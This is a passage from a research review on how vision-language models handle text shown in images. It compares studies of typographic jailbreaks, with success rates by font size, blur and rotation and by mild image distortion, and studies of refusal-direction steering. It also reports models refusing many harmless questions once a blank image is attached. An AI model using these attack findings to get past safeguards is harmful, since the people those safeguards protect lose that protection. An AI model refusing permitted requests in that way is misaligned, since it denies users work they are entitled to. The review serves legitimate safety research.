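Telling Claude to ignore the blank image lowered its refusal rate on the sensitive-sounding questions only from 64% to 52%, compared with 10% without an image. The blank image alone had barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate, but adding a system message telling it to disregard the image raised the rate from 14% to 47%.

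Zhang and colleagues then repeated the instruction on Gemini 2.5 Flash without an image. A message asking the model to respond to the text raised the refusal rate from 14% to 24%, and adding that any attached file was meaningless raised it to 40%. Since there was no image, this model was reacting to the wording around the question. This fits the framing account better than any account based on how images enter the backbone.

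### When an image makes a model less careful

With a blank image, harmful answers from Mistral's open model Pixtral 12B rose from 48% to 81%, while its refusals of harmless questions hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful answers rose by 39 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a smaller version of a model in the FigStep experiments.

That rise matters for FigStep because its typed controls came without any picture. Gong and colleagues measured a 32-point rise when they moved the request into an image. If adding any image also made the larger LLaVA's answers less safe, some of that 32-point rise may have come from the presence of an image rather than the location of the words. The tests used different sizes of LLaVA and different requests, so the results can't show how much.

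When a blank image does make a model more careful, the extra refusals mostly affect people with harmless questions. Suppose Claude receives 10,000 borderline requests, and 1% of them are harmful. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, attaching a blank image to each would prevent 18 harmful answers and cause about 5,050 extra refusals of harmless questions, or about 280 for each harmful answer prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harmful answers are and how common harmful requests are in practice. Zhang and colleagues measured neither.

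### Converted datasets and moral dilemmas

Researchers can also convert existing text tests into image tests automatically. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) built a process that finds the harmful content in a typed prompt and moves it into an image as text. They found that open models became more vulnerable when given these images, and did much worse than closed frontier models.

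Downer and colleagues call these prompt injection attacks, but the harmful text comes from the original prompt, so the attack is closer to a jailbreak. Their process also summarises text, so the text and image versions may differ in wording as well as in format. The researchers had people check the summaries and the choice of harmful concepts, which makes a serious change of meaning less likely. The result agrees with the older FigStep experiments on open models, but it does not separate the effect of moving the words into an image from the effect of adding an image.

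Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested models on moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Each dilemma came in three forms: a typed description, an image containing both a drawn scene and the description, and a typed caption. The model wrote the caption itself by describing the image and copying out its text, then made its decision from the caption.

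The captions also test the token-channel account's prediction that refusal returns once the model has copied the text out, and the results from two sets of dilemmas fit it. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 0.55% of typed descriptions, 0.91% of captions and 0.06% of images in one set, and 1.06%, 1.03% and 0.51% in the other.

Gemini's refusal rates are too low to support a strong conclusion about safety training. Yang and colleagues describe the rate as high for text and captions and near zero for images, but it never exceeded about 1%. They had also set the adjustable safety filters to block nothing. Answering yes or no to an imaginary dilemma isn't obviously harmful, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean the model is less safe.

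On some models, the decisions changed much more than the refusals. As the number of lives saved rose relative to the number lost, Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 with typed descriptions, but stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 with images. The model could copy the text in these images almost perfectly, so misreading is an unlikely explanation. A model that can transcribe text from an image may still not use it as it would use typed text. But these images also added a drawn scene, which may have distracted the model.

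### Which accounts survive

The strict token-channel account fails for the ten models that Li and colleagues tested, all of which often refused harmful requests that arrived only as pixels. A weaker version could hold that a model internally turns lettering into something like typed words, and that the check responds to those. In practice, this would be hard to distinguish from a check that responds to meaning. The strict account may still be right about older models whose backbones received no safety training with images, such as the MiniGPT-4 models in FigStep, because nobody has run the neutral-query test on them.

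The shared-meaning account explains the small differences between typed and pictured requests on most of the models Li and colleagues tested, as well as many of the failures with visual riddles. It can't explain the effect of a blank image, which doesn't change the meaning of a typed question and gives the model nothing to misread. Meaning is at most one of several things that determine whether a model refuses.

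The displaced-signal account fits the largest number of results, partly because it is flexible. To fit them, the shift has to be upwards for Claude Sonnet 4.6, downwards for Pixtral and close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the account doesn't predict which shift a given model will have. It would be more convincing if researchers could measure the shift inside a model and use it to predict refusals of new requests.

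Framing still matters, since Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more questions when the prompt only mentioned an attachment, but it can't be the whole explanation either. When Zhang and colleagues kept the wording about an image the same, adding a blank image still raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals by 20 points. The most plausible explanation for current models is therefore a combination of the displaced-signal and framing accounts, with misreading responsible for some of the remaining differences. None of these experiments combined all the necessary controls: borderline requests, the same task in text and in an image, an irrelevant image beside the typed version, and a separate check that the model could read the version in the image.

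## How well models read text in images, and where they read it

A model can't recognise a harmful request that it has misread, so poor reading is the simplest explanation for missed refusals. If the shared-meaning account is right, refusals should fail only where reading fails. Ordinary exam questions are a good way to test reading separately from refusal, because they have correct answers and models rarely refuse them. Such tests suggest that current models read plain lettering accurately but often use it less well than the same words given as typed text.

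### The same question, typed and drawn

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, each presented once as typed text and once as an image of the text. Two thirds of the questions also came with a separate picture, which was the same in both versions. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 31.0 percentage points when the question was an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points and GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. Larger models did not always lose less. Qwen3-VL-30B lost 15.9 points, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.7.

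Some of the loss comes from misreading the text. GLM-4.1V lost 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 with very small text and 9.2 with a handwriting-style typeface. Its loss almost disappeared with large, plain lettering.

Liu and colleagues also ran the images through a separate text-recognition program and gave the models its typed output. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 52.3% to 56.0%, compared with 59.1% for the original typed questions. InternVL3.5-8B went from 50.2% to 56.9%, compared with 59.3%. The program's output and the original questions both reached the models as typed text, so the remaining gap must come from recognition errors or lost formatting. Liu and colleagues instead take it as a sign that models handle text differently when it arrives as pixels. The part of the gap that the program closed could reflect such a difference, or the program may just read text in images better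 than the models do.

### Correct reading, worse answers

A fairer test uses each model's own transcription. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) rendered 500 maths problems as black-on-white images and asked four models to copy them out. They then gave each model its own transcript as a typed problem.

| Model | Typed problem | Model's own transcript | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% |
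| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

With the transcripts, every model scored about as well as it did on typed problems. The models could therefore read the problems well enough to solve them, but they did worse when they worked directly from the image.

Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 92% of the problems it answered wrongly from an image. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and got about a quarter of them wrong even when given them as typed text. Most of its wrong answers would therefore have followed a correct transcription anyway.

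The gap persists in recent models, especially on hard questions. On graduate-level science questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 76.1% when the questions were typed and 66.0% when they were shown as images. Qwen3.6-27B scored 73.9% and 65.6%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% and 77.8%. On the maths problems, the same models lost only 2 to 3 points. These figures compare only typed questions with questions shown as images, so misreading may account for part of the loss.

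### Shorter answers to drawn questions

One possible reason is that models write out less of their reasoning when a question arrives as an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested seven models on seven sets of questions. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for questions shown as images. Pixtral 12B's averaged 115 and 23.

In one problem, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles an hour over the whole trail. When the problem was typed, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that she had one hour left for the last 6 miles, and answered 6. When the same problem was shown as an image, the model wrote only "12".

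Performance fell most on arithmetic. On school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with typed text and 30.7% with images. It could clearly read the images, because it scored 94.8% when it first transcribed each image and then solved the typed copy in a separate query. InternVL3.5-8B scored 95.3% with both typed text and images, so image input doesn't inevitably cause such a drop.

Images even helped with some material. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the typed text and 77.3% with images of the pages. It still scored 70.5% when Sun and colleagues rendered the typed text as plain images, so the original page layout can't be the main reason for the improvement.

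Sun and colleagues then sorted 4,195 errors into categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and people reviewed. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on typed questions and 16.7% of those on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that images discourage models from working step by step but leave their knowledge and logic intact. The shares support only part of this conclusion, because if a model makes more errors in total and the share of factual ones stays the same, it is making more factual errors too.

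Misreading seems to explain little of the loss in accuracy. Across models and tasks, the correlation between the rate of misread words and accuracy was only −0.24. But this is a crude measure, because the rate counts a harmless misreading of "the" the same as a misread digit that ruins an answer.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully shown that shorter reasoning causes the lower accuracy. Lau and colleagues checked whether response length could explain their results and still found a gap. Shorter reasoning therefore probably explains large losses, such as Qwen3-VL-8B's on school maths, better than it explains the smaller losses in newer models.

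### Training a model on its own typed answers

To narrow the gap, Sun and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. They had the model solve typed training problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and paired each solution with an image of its problem. They then trained it to produce the same solution from the image. The training adjusted only the language backbone, used about 7,000 examples and took around two hours on one GPU for the maths problems.

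Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.7% to 92.7% on drawn maths problems and slightly, from 93.6% to 94.1%, on typed ones. Training on maths alone also raised InternVL3-8B's score on drawn general-knowledge questions from 33.9% to 68.0%. In a version that trained the whole model, keeping the incorrect solutions as well lowered the score by only about 1 point. This suggests that the model mainly learned to write out its working.

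The vision encoder stayed unchanged in the main experiment, so it must already have supplied enough information to solve the problems. Training only the encoder also worked fairly well, raising the score to 85.3%. The missing step could therefore be restored by changing either the image vectors or how the backbone responds to them.

A model that skips reasoning steps when it sees an image might also skip reasoning about whether a request is harmful, though Sun and colleagues did not test refusals. In the neutral-query test by Li and colleagues, both models with "Thinking" in their names refused fewer requests in images than typed ones. This fits the idea, but the test did not measure how much the models reasoned.

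### Writing that people can read and models can't

Models can also fail to read writing that people find easy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, cut up the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words into halves, coloured one half red and the other green, and laid one over the other. Ten volunteers scored 100%. The best score for any model was 5.2% on the idioms and 20% on the English words, and telling the models how the images were made helped only a little. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so newer ones may do better.

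Text in an image works poorly as a jailbreak if the model can't read it. Such text is a bigger problem when a model screens images for harmful messages between people, who may be able to read what the model can't. For the same reason, researchers can't judge whether a model has read the text by looking at the image themselves.

### Reading losses and refusal losses

If misreading were the main cause of missed refusals, the models that read worst should lose the most refusals when a request moves into an image. Five models appear in both VISTA-Bench and the test by Li and colleagues. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when plain lettering replaced typed text.

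| Model | Accuracy on questions | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | −3.1 | −17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −6.5 | −13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.7 | −11.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −9.1 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −6.7 | −1.9 |

GLM-4.1V lost the most refusals but little accuracy, while InternVL3.5-8B lost the most accuracy but few refusals. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that models that read text in images poorly are the ones that fail to refuse. The pattern is closer to the opposite, though with only five models this could easily be chance. Harmful requests are also usually shorter and easier to read than the exam questions used to measure accuracy.

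Tests with blank images support the same conclusion. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) added plain white images to typed exam questions, and accuracy changed by no more than 1 point. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, however, a blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse sensitive-sounding questions far more often. The two studies used different questions and may not have tested the same models, but refusal seems much easier to disturb than knowledge.

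In their main test, Hua and colleagues replaced words in exam questions with pictures of what the words named. The scores of 42 models fell by an average of 19.6 points, but they fell much less when the replacements were images of the words themselves. Pictures evidently convey a specific meaning less reliably than images of words do, which may partly explain why the models Li and colleagues tested refused fewer harmful pictures than harmful words.

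### Attacks need legible text

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), a study by Cisco researchers, measured how legibility affects attacks. The researchers sent 1,000 ready-made jailbreak prompts to four models, both as typed text and as images in 12 text sizes. The images came with a typed instruction to follow the instructions in the image. The table gives attack success rates, apparently with one try per request. The AI judge was lenient and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained any information useful to the attacker.

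| Version | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Attack success rose steeply as text size increased from 6 to 10 pixels, then levelled off. The models probably couldn't read much of the smallest text, and once the text was legible, making it larger didn't help the attacker.

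On GPT-4o and Claude, typed attacks worked far better than attacks in images, whatever the size of the lettering. This may be partly because some prompts were designed for typed text. One type, GCG, adds strings of characters that an automated search has found to weaken refusals. Its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 76.4% when typed to 4.9% in images. But more ordinary jailbreak prompts also did worse in images, with their success rate on Claude falling from 42.8% to 21.0%. Since larger lettering made no difference, legibility is unlikely to explain the whole gap. These two models may be more cautious with images, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was with blank ones.

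### Distance from the source text

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether a simple measurement could predict the success of an attack. They used embedding models, which turn both images and text into vectors and give similar vectors to similar content. After scaling every vector to length 1, they measured the distance *d* between each image and its source text. This distance depends only on the angle θ between the two vectors:

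*d* = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

Embeddings that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and perpendicular ones have a distance of about 1.41. With one embedding model, the average distance between images of text and the text itself fell from 1.265 with 6-pixel lettering to 1.090 with 28-pixel lettering.

Attacks succeeded more often when the distance was smaller, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.93 across the four target models and two embedding models. However, each correlation uses just 12 points, one average for each text size, and depends heavily on the two smallest sizes. Recalculating it from the published averages for text of 10 pixels and above, with the same embedding model, gives −0.57 for Qwen3-VL-4B, −0.13 for Mistral, +0.21 for GPT-4o and +0.80 for Claude. The distance therefore mostly distinguishes legible text from illegible text, and doesn't consistently predict which legible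 image will get past a refusal.

The researchers also blurred, rotated and recoloured 20-pixel text. Heavy blur cut the success rate on Claude from 18.0% to 0.7% and on Mistral from 74.5% to 26.7%. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate on both models but left it at about 6% on GPT-4o.

### Misread requests and refused ones

In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) counted refusals separately from failures to read the image. They reused the correlations from the earlier Cisco study, so their paper doesn't independently confirm them. They also ran a new experiment on 50 requests whose images were hard to read, making small changes to each image that moved its embedding closer to that of the typed request.

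With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of the 50 original images and refused 10. After the changes, it failed to read only 10, refused 28, and gave one harmful answer. So for most of these requests, better reading led to a refusal. The shared-meaning account predicts this for a model that refuses reliably. The result would be hard to explain if the refusal check ignored text in images.

Claude's results were less reassuring. With heavily blurred text, its empty responses fell from 39 to 14 and its harmful answers rose from 0 to 14. With text rotated 90 degrees, its refusals fell from 27 to 19 and its harmful answers rose from 0 to 11. Balakrishnan and Mendapara argue that the changes can weaken refusals as well as restore legibility.

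The way they chose the 50 requests makes this less certain. They kept only requests where the typed attack had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude and the degraded image had failed on both. Some of these requests might have succeeded on a second try with no change to the image. Retrying the original images, or adding random changes of the same size to them, would have shown how many.

### Unusual images that models understand but don't refuse

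Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* that mildly distorted images were often more effective attacks than clean or heavily distorted ones, which seems to contradict the Cisco results. OOD, or "out of distribution", means unlike the data a model trained on.

In one test, researchers cut images into blocks and shuffled them. GPT-4o mini refused 84.1% of requests when the image was intact, 73.5% with four shuffled blocks and 63.1% with 25. Its scores on two tests of whether it understood the harmful intent barely changed with four blocks and fell somewhat with 25. GPT-5 refused less often too, falling from 97.7% with an intact image to 91.1% with four blocks and 85.2% with 25. Its answers were most harmful with four blocks, even though it refused least often with 25.

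Zhou and colleagues explain this by splitting the attack success rate into three factors:

success = *I* × (1 − *r*) × *q*

Here *I* is the chance that the model recognizes the harmful intent, *r* is the chance that it refuses once it has, and *q* is the chance that an answer it doesn't refuse is actually harmful. Suppose that for a clean image *I* is 0.95, *r* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8. The attack then succeeds 7.6% of the time. If mild distortion lowers *I* to 0.9 and *r* to 0.7 but leaves *q* at 0.8, success rises to 21.6%. If heavy distortion lowers the three values to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, success falls back to 7.2%.

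The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. When Zhou and colleagues measured refusals, they typed the harmful question beside the shuffled image, so the model could read the question however scrambled the image was. The test is therefore closer to the blank-image experiments than to a typographic attack. Their measure of understanding is also doubtful. GPT-5 labelled only 5.6% of the requests with intact images as harmful but refused nearly all of them, possibly because it refused the labelling task too.

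### Whether the two findings conflict

The formula shows how both findings can be true. The Cisco tests start with text too small to read, so *I* rises sharply as the text gets larger and accounts for most of the change in attack success. Zhou and colleagues start with images that the model already understands and usually refuses, so *I* can rise only a little and a fall in *r* matters more. Both groups find that heavy distortion makes attacks fail.

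They also measure different things. The Cisco distance is between an image and its own text, while Zhou and colleagues are concerned with how far an image is from the examples in safety training. An image of clear lettering in an odd typeface could be close to its text and still unlike anything the model has learned to refuse.

If Zhou and colleagues are right, lettering that is slightly odd but easy to read should draw out more harmful answers than clean lettering. The Cisco data show little sign of this. Moderate blur slightly lowered attack success on all four models, and inverted colours made almost no difference. Claude gave harmful answers most often at 10 pixels, about the smallest legible size, but the rate was only 3 points higher than at the next size. That difference may mean nothing, since two measurements of the same 20-pixel setting on Qwen3-VL-4B differed by 5 points. Better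 evidence for Zhou and colleagues comes from FC-Attack, where a decorative typeface made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer more harmful requests. Slightly odd lettering may therefore weaken refusals on some models, but this isn't a general rule.

### The heads that read

In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the backbone that read text in images. They hid short passages in images of long texts, asked models to find them, and looked for attention heads that focused on the right patches as the model wrote each word of the answer. They called these OCR (optical character recognition) heads and compared them with retrieval heads, which copy words from typed text.

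They concluded that the two groups are distinct. In Qwen2-VL-7B, 35% of the heads in either group belonged to both, and in InternVL2-8B, 13% did. Disabling heads gave some support to this conclusion. In InternVL2-8B, disabling the 20 strongest OCR heads reduced the score on questions about document images from 39.1 to 24.2, while disabling 20 retrieval heads reduced it only to 38.2. On one set of typed questions, disabling the retrieval heads had the larger effect, reducing the score from 35.8 to 25.7, while disabling the OCR heads reduced it only to 34.8.

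That pattern resembles the double dissociation that supports dual-route theories of human reading, but it was less clear in other tests. On another set of typed questions, disabling either group made little difference to InternVL2-8B. Disabling the retrieval heads made Qwen2-VL-7B worse at both typed questions and document images.

In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that reading an image is mostly repeated copying by machinery the model already uses for typed words. They had two small Qwen models transcribe text, tables and formulas in full, and separately found the heads that copy from typed text. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of transcription, 13 to 17 were also among the top 20 for copying typed text.

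The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Two groups of 20 heads that share 13 contain 27 distinct heads, so their overlap by Baek and colleagues' measure is 48%. The 35% Baek and colleagues report for Qwen2-VL-7B would correspond to about 10 shared heads out of 20. The tasks also differ, since finding one answer in a long text requires more searching than transcribing a page from start to finish.

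When Huangfu and colleagues disabled the top 20 typed-copying heads in Qwen2-VL-2B, the share of wrong characters in transcriptions rose from about 11% to 62%. Disabling the top 20 text-reading heads cut the model's success at retrieving typed text from 91% to 36%. In Qwen3-VL-2B, disabling 27 text-reading heads reduced typed retrieval only from 100% to 97%, but disabling the heads that read tables or formulas reduced it to between 34% and 41%.

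The overlap complicates safety tests, because researchers often ask a model to transcribe a harmful request to check that it has understood it. Feucht and colleagues found that a language model can copy text through one set of attention heads and handle its meaning through another. If a vision-language model transcribes mainly by copying, a perfect transcript shows that it recognised the letters, but not that it processed the meaning as it would for typed text. Lau and colleagues found that models could copy out maths problems that they then failed to solve from the image, which fits this explanation.

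### How deep in the backbone image text matters

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the layers where the backbone depends on text from an image. They painted out the lettering in copies of photographs that contained signs, labels or screens. At each layer, they subtracted the model's internal state for the altered copy from its state for the original, then found the few directions in which these differences varied most. In Qwen3-VL-4B, one direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation at layer 17.

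Next they removed these directions while the model answered questions about text in images. If **h** is the internal state at a layer and **p**₁ to **p**ₙ are the directions, each of length 1, the altered state is

**h**′ = **h** − Σ (**h** · **p**ᵢ) **p**ᵢ

This leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The table shows the layer at which removal lowered accuracy the most, how far through the backbone that layer is, and how many points of accuracy the model lost.

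| Model | Signs and labels in photos | Mixed text-reading test | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Layer 18 (50%), −69.6 | Layer 30 (83%), −30.8 | Layer 4 (11%), −22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Layer 26 (93%), −62.4 | Layer 26 (93%), −20.0 | Layer 26 (93%), −72.0 |
| Phi-4 | Layer 8 (25%), −44.3 | Layer 1 (3%), −4.0 | Layer 10 (31%), −18.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Layer 2 (6%), −75.3 | Layer 2 (6%), −69.0 | Layer 17 (49%), −29.0 |

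For signs and labels, the most sensitive layer was halfway through Qwen3-VL-4B, at layer 18, but only 6% to 25% of the way through InternVL3.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to how the models take in images. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 add image vectors only at the input, while Qwen3-VL also adds image features to its first three layers, which doesn't obviously explain a peak as late as layer 18. The peak also moves with the type of image and the size of the model, so there is no fixed layer at which models recognize lettering as text.

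The removal was more precise in some models than in others. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing the directions at layers 17 to 19 left spatial reasoning almost intact and raised a counting score from 91.4% to 95.7%. In InternVL3.5, removing a single direction at layer 2 cut the spatial reasoning score from 69.2% to 25.0%. That direction must have carried much more than information about text, so the early peak could partly reflect general damage to the model's vision.

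### Two entrances to a shared backbone

Typed and drawn text enter the model differently, but in the Qwen models they then depend on many of the same copying heads. These results don't support a strict two-route picture, in which the two kinds of text stay apart until late in the model. The routes are at most partly separate, and how separate they are varies between models and tasks.

A rough comparison of two models gives no support to a weaker version of the two-route idea, that models are less likely to refuse because text from images arrives late. If Qwen3-VL can use lettering only from the middle of the backbone onwards, any earlier layers that help it recognise a harmful typed request would miss a drawn one. InternVL3.5, where lettering seems to matter almost from the start, should then keep more of its refusals when requests move into images. But when Li and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter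 versions, InternVL3.5 lost 3.1 points and Qwen3-VL lost 1.9. The comparison is rough because Steinberg and Gal, who found a similar mid-depth peak in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, tested only the smaller InternVL3.5.

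## What happens to the refusal signal inside the model

Typed words and words drawn in an image can pass through much of the same backbone and still differ in how strongly they trigger a refusal. With open models, researchers can examine this directly by recording the model's internal state while it processes a request, and by altering that state to see whether the answer changes. Most of these measurements compare typed requests with photographs, so they apply only indirectly to words drawn in an image.

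### Separate clusters for text, overlapping ones for images

Gong and colleagues examined the internal states of the three models from their six-version comparison. They took their prohibited questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and had GPT-4 write 50 harmless counterparts for each topic. They gave the models every question in three forms: as plain text, as a typed completion task, and as a FigStep image. They then plotted the last layer's state for each input as a dot.

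In LLaVA and the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate clusters in both typed forms but overlapped when presented as images. Gong and colleagues infer that the models' safety constraints apply to text but not to image vectors. In CogVLM, the two kinds of question overlapped in all three forms. Gong's team suggests this is because CogVLM closely integrates its vision and language parts, but CogVLM also often misunderstood typed questions, which could explain the overlap too.

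Overlap in such a plot is only weak evidence that the model fails to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The plot uses t-SNE, which squeezes points with thousands of coordinates into two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Suppose each state has 4,096 coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful request raises just one of them by 3. Two harmless states are then typically 90.51 apart, and a harmless and a harmful state 90.56 apart. A method that works from distances would mix the two groups, but a threshold on that one coordinate would sort 93% of the requests correctly. Gong and colleagues reported no measure of separation in the full space.

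The choice of layer also matters because the last layer's state at the end of the input largely determines the model's next word. If a model is about to answer one question with "I'm sorry" and another with "Here are", the two states will differ whatever caused the refusal. FigStep prompts request the items of a numbered list, so a model that complies will start harmful and harmless answers similarly. The overlap between the states could therefore be a result of the missing refusals rather than their cause.

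The plot also omits plain questions written in an image, a format in which LLaVA never gave a harmful answer. If harmful and harmless questions had separated in that format, it would have shown that putting text in an image doesn't by itself erase the difference between them.

### The refusal direction, and how an image can hide it

The refusal direction gives a more precise measurement. At a chosen layer, researchers average the states for typed harmful requests that the model refuses and for typed harmless ones that it answers, then subtract:

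**r** = **μ**(refused) − **μ**(answered)

Researchers usually scale **r** to length 1, so the dot product **h** · **r** measures how far a new state **h** lies along that direction. D'Incà and colleagues note that earlier work on text-only models found that removing this direction stops refusals, so in those models the direction helps cause them.

A two-coordinate example shows how an image can interfere with the refusal signal. Suppose typed harmful requests have an average state of (1, 1) and typed harmless ones have an average of (−1, 1). The refusal direction is the difference between them, (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. The first coordinate therefore measures refusal, with zero as the boundary between the two groups. Suppose also that every image adds (4, 3) to the state, whatever the image shows. The last column gives the cosine similarity with the refusal direction,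 which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

| Request | State | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, typed | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Harmless, typed | (−1, 1) | −0.71 |
| Harmful, in an image | (5, 4) | 0.78 |
| Harmless, in an image | (3, 4) | 0.60 |

Both image requests now lie well above zero, so a rule that works for typed text would label both as harmful. The gap in cosine similarity has shrunk from 1.41 to 0.18. Subtracting (4, 3) from the image states restores the original values and gap.

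The first coordinates differ by 2 throughout, so the offset obscures the difference but does not remove it. Subtracting the offset can correct this kind of shift, as in the displaced-signal account, but it cannot correct a weakened signal.

### A direction learned from text works on pictures

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models. They computed refusal directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed instructions, leaving out any that the model didn't refuse or answer as expected. They then had the models caption pictures from a collection of 5,000 pairs, each with a safe picture and an unsafe one, and measured how well the text direction told the two apart:

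separation = average cos(**h**, **r**) for unsafe pictures − average cos(**h**, **r**) for safe pictures

The separation was close to zero in Gemma 3 4B and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. In Gemma, safe and unsafe pictures both produced states that leaned strongly towards refusal, much like the two image requests in the example.

D'Incà and colleagues estimated the offset by running plain images in random colours through each model and averaging the states. When they subtracted this average, the separation rose across layers in all three models. They plot the rise without giving figures, and some of it is arithmetic, since removing a large shared component widens the gap in cosine similarity even if the underlying difference stays the same. The result still shows that the difference was already present in the original states and that plain images are enough to uncover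 it.

They then used the direction to change the models' answers. At one layer, their method subtracts the offset and checks whether the state leans towards refusal. If it does, the method pushes the state further that way. Otherwise, it leaves the state unchanged. The table shows how often five models refused to caption the pictures. Without steering, none of the models refused more than 0.5% of the safe pictures.

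| Model | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, steered | Safe, steered | Safe, steered without subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 99.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

Pushing any model's state far enough towards refusal will make it refuse, so the increase in refusals on unsafe pictures is weak evidence by itself. The difference between unsafe and safe pictures, such as 78.5% against 2.2% on Qwen3-VL, is better evidence. A direction learned only from typed requests could separate unsafe pictures from safe ones, which would be surprising if the model's internal representations of pictures and text had nothing in common.

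The subtraction was necessary for some models. Without it, steering made Molmo2 refuse nearly every picture, safe or unsafe. Eight coloured images worked almost as well as the 128 in the main experiment, as we would expect if the offset is nearly constant.

Steering also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a set of exam questions with pictures from 50.8% to 38.2%, and on a harder set from 35.6% to 24.5%. The model lost about a quarter of its correct answers on the easier set, which is more than the "modest" over-refusal D'Incà and colleagues describe. The other four models' accuracy did not fall. It is debatable whether a model should refuse to describe an unsafe picture, so the captioning test is a better measure of how well the direction sorts pictures than of safety.

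The HADES attack comes closest to testing text in images, because its images combine harmful pictures with written cues. With a neutral typed instruction, the five models refused 16.7% to 65.3% of these images. Steering raised that to between 59.2% and 99.5%. HADES has no harmless images for comparison, so these figures don't measure how selective the steering was. They also don't separate the effect of the words from that of the pictures.

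D'Incà and colleagues also tried the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the same model shown in FigStep's plot. It refused only 33 of the 100 harmful typed instructions, so they had little data for computing a direction. Steering still raised its refusals of unsafe pictures by 28.1 percentage points and of HADES images by 32.1, and the model continued to accept safe pictures. A model's internal states can therefore contain a usable difference between harmful and harmless pictures even when its harmful and harmless image requests overlap in a plot.

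### The measured shift leans towards refusal

The image offset that D'Incà and colleagues measured moves requests toward refusal, so it doesn't explain why typographic attacks succeed.

If a state's position along the text direction alone determined refusal, the models should have refused almost every picture, but they captioned nearly all the safe ones and most of the unsafe ones. The threshold that works for typed requests evidently doesn't apply to pictures. Later layers may have learned to discount the part of the state that all images share, since caption training includes millions of examples of answering when a picture is present. The offset may also come partly from the wording of the typed instruction that accompanies the picture.

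A shift towards refusal fits better with over-refusal. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B refused many more sensitive-sounding questions when they came with a blank white image. D'Incà and colleagues also used blank images, in plain colours, so the offset they measured might be the internal cause of this effect. If it is, models with a larger offset should also refuse more questions when a blank image is attached. Neither group made that comparison.

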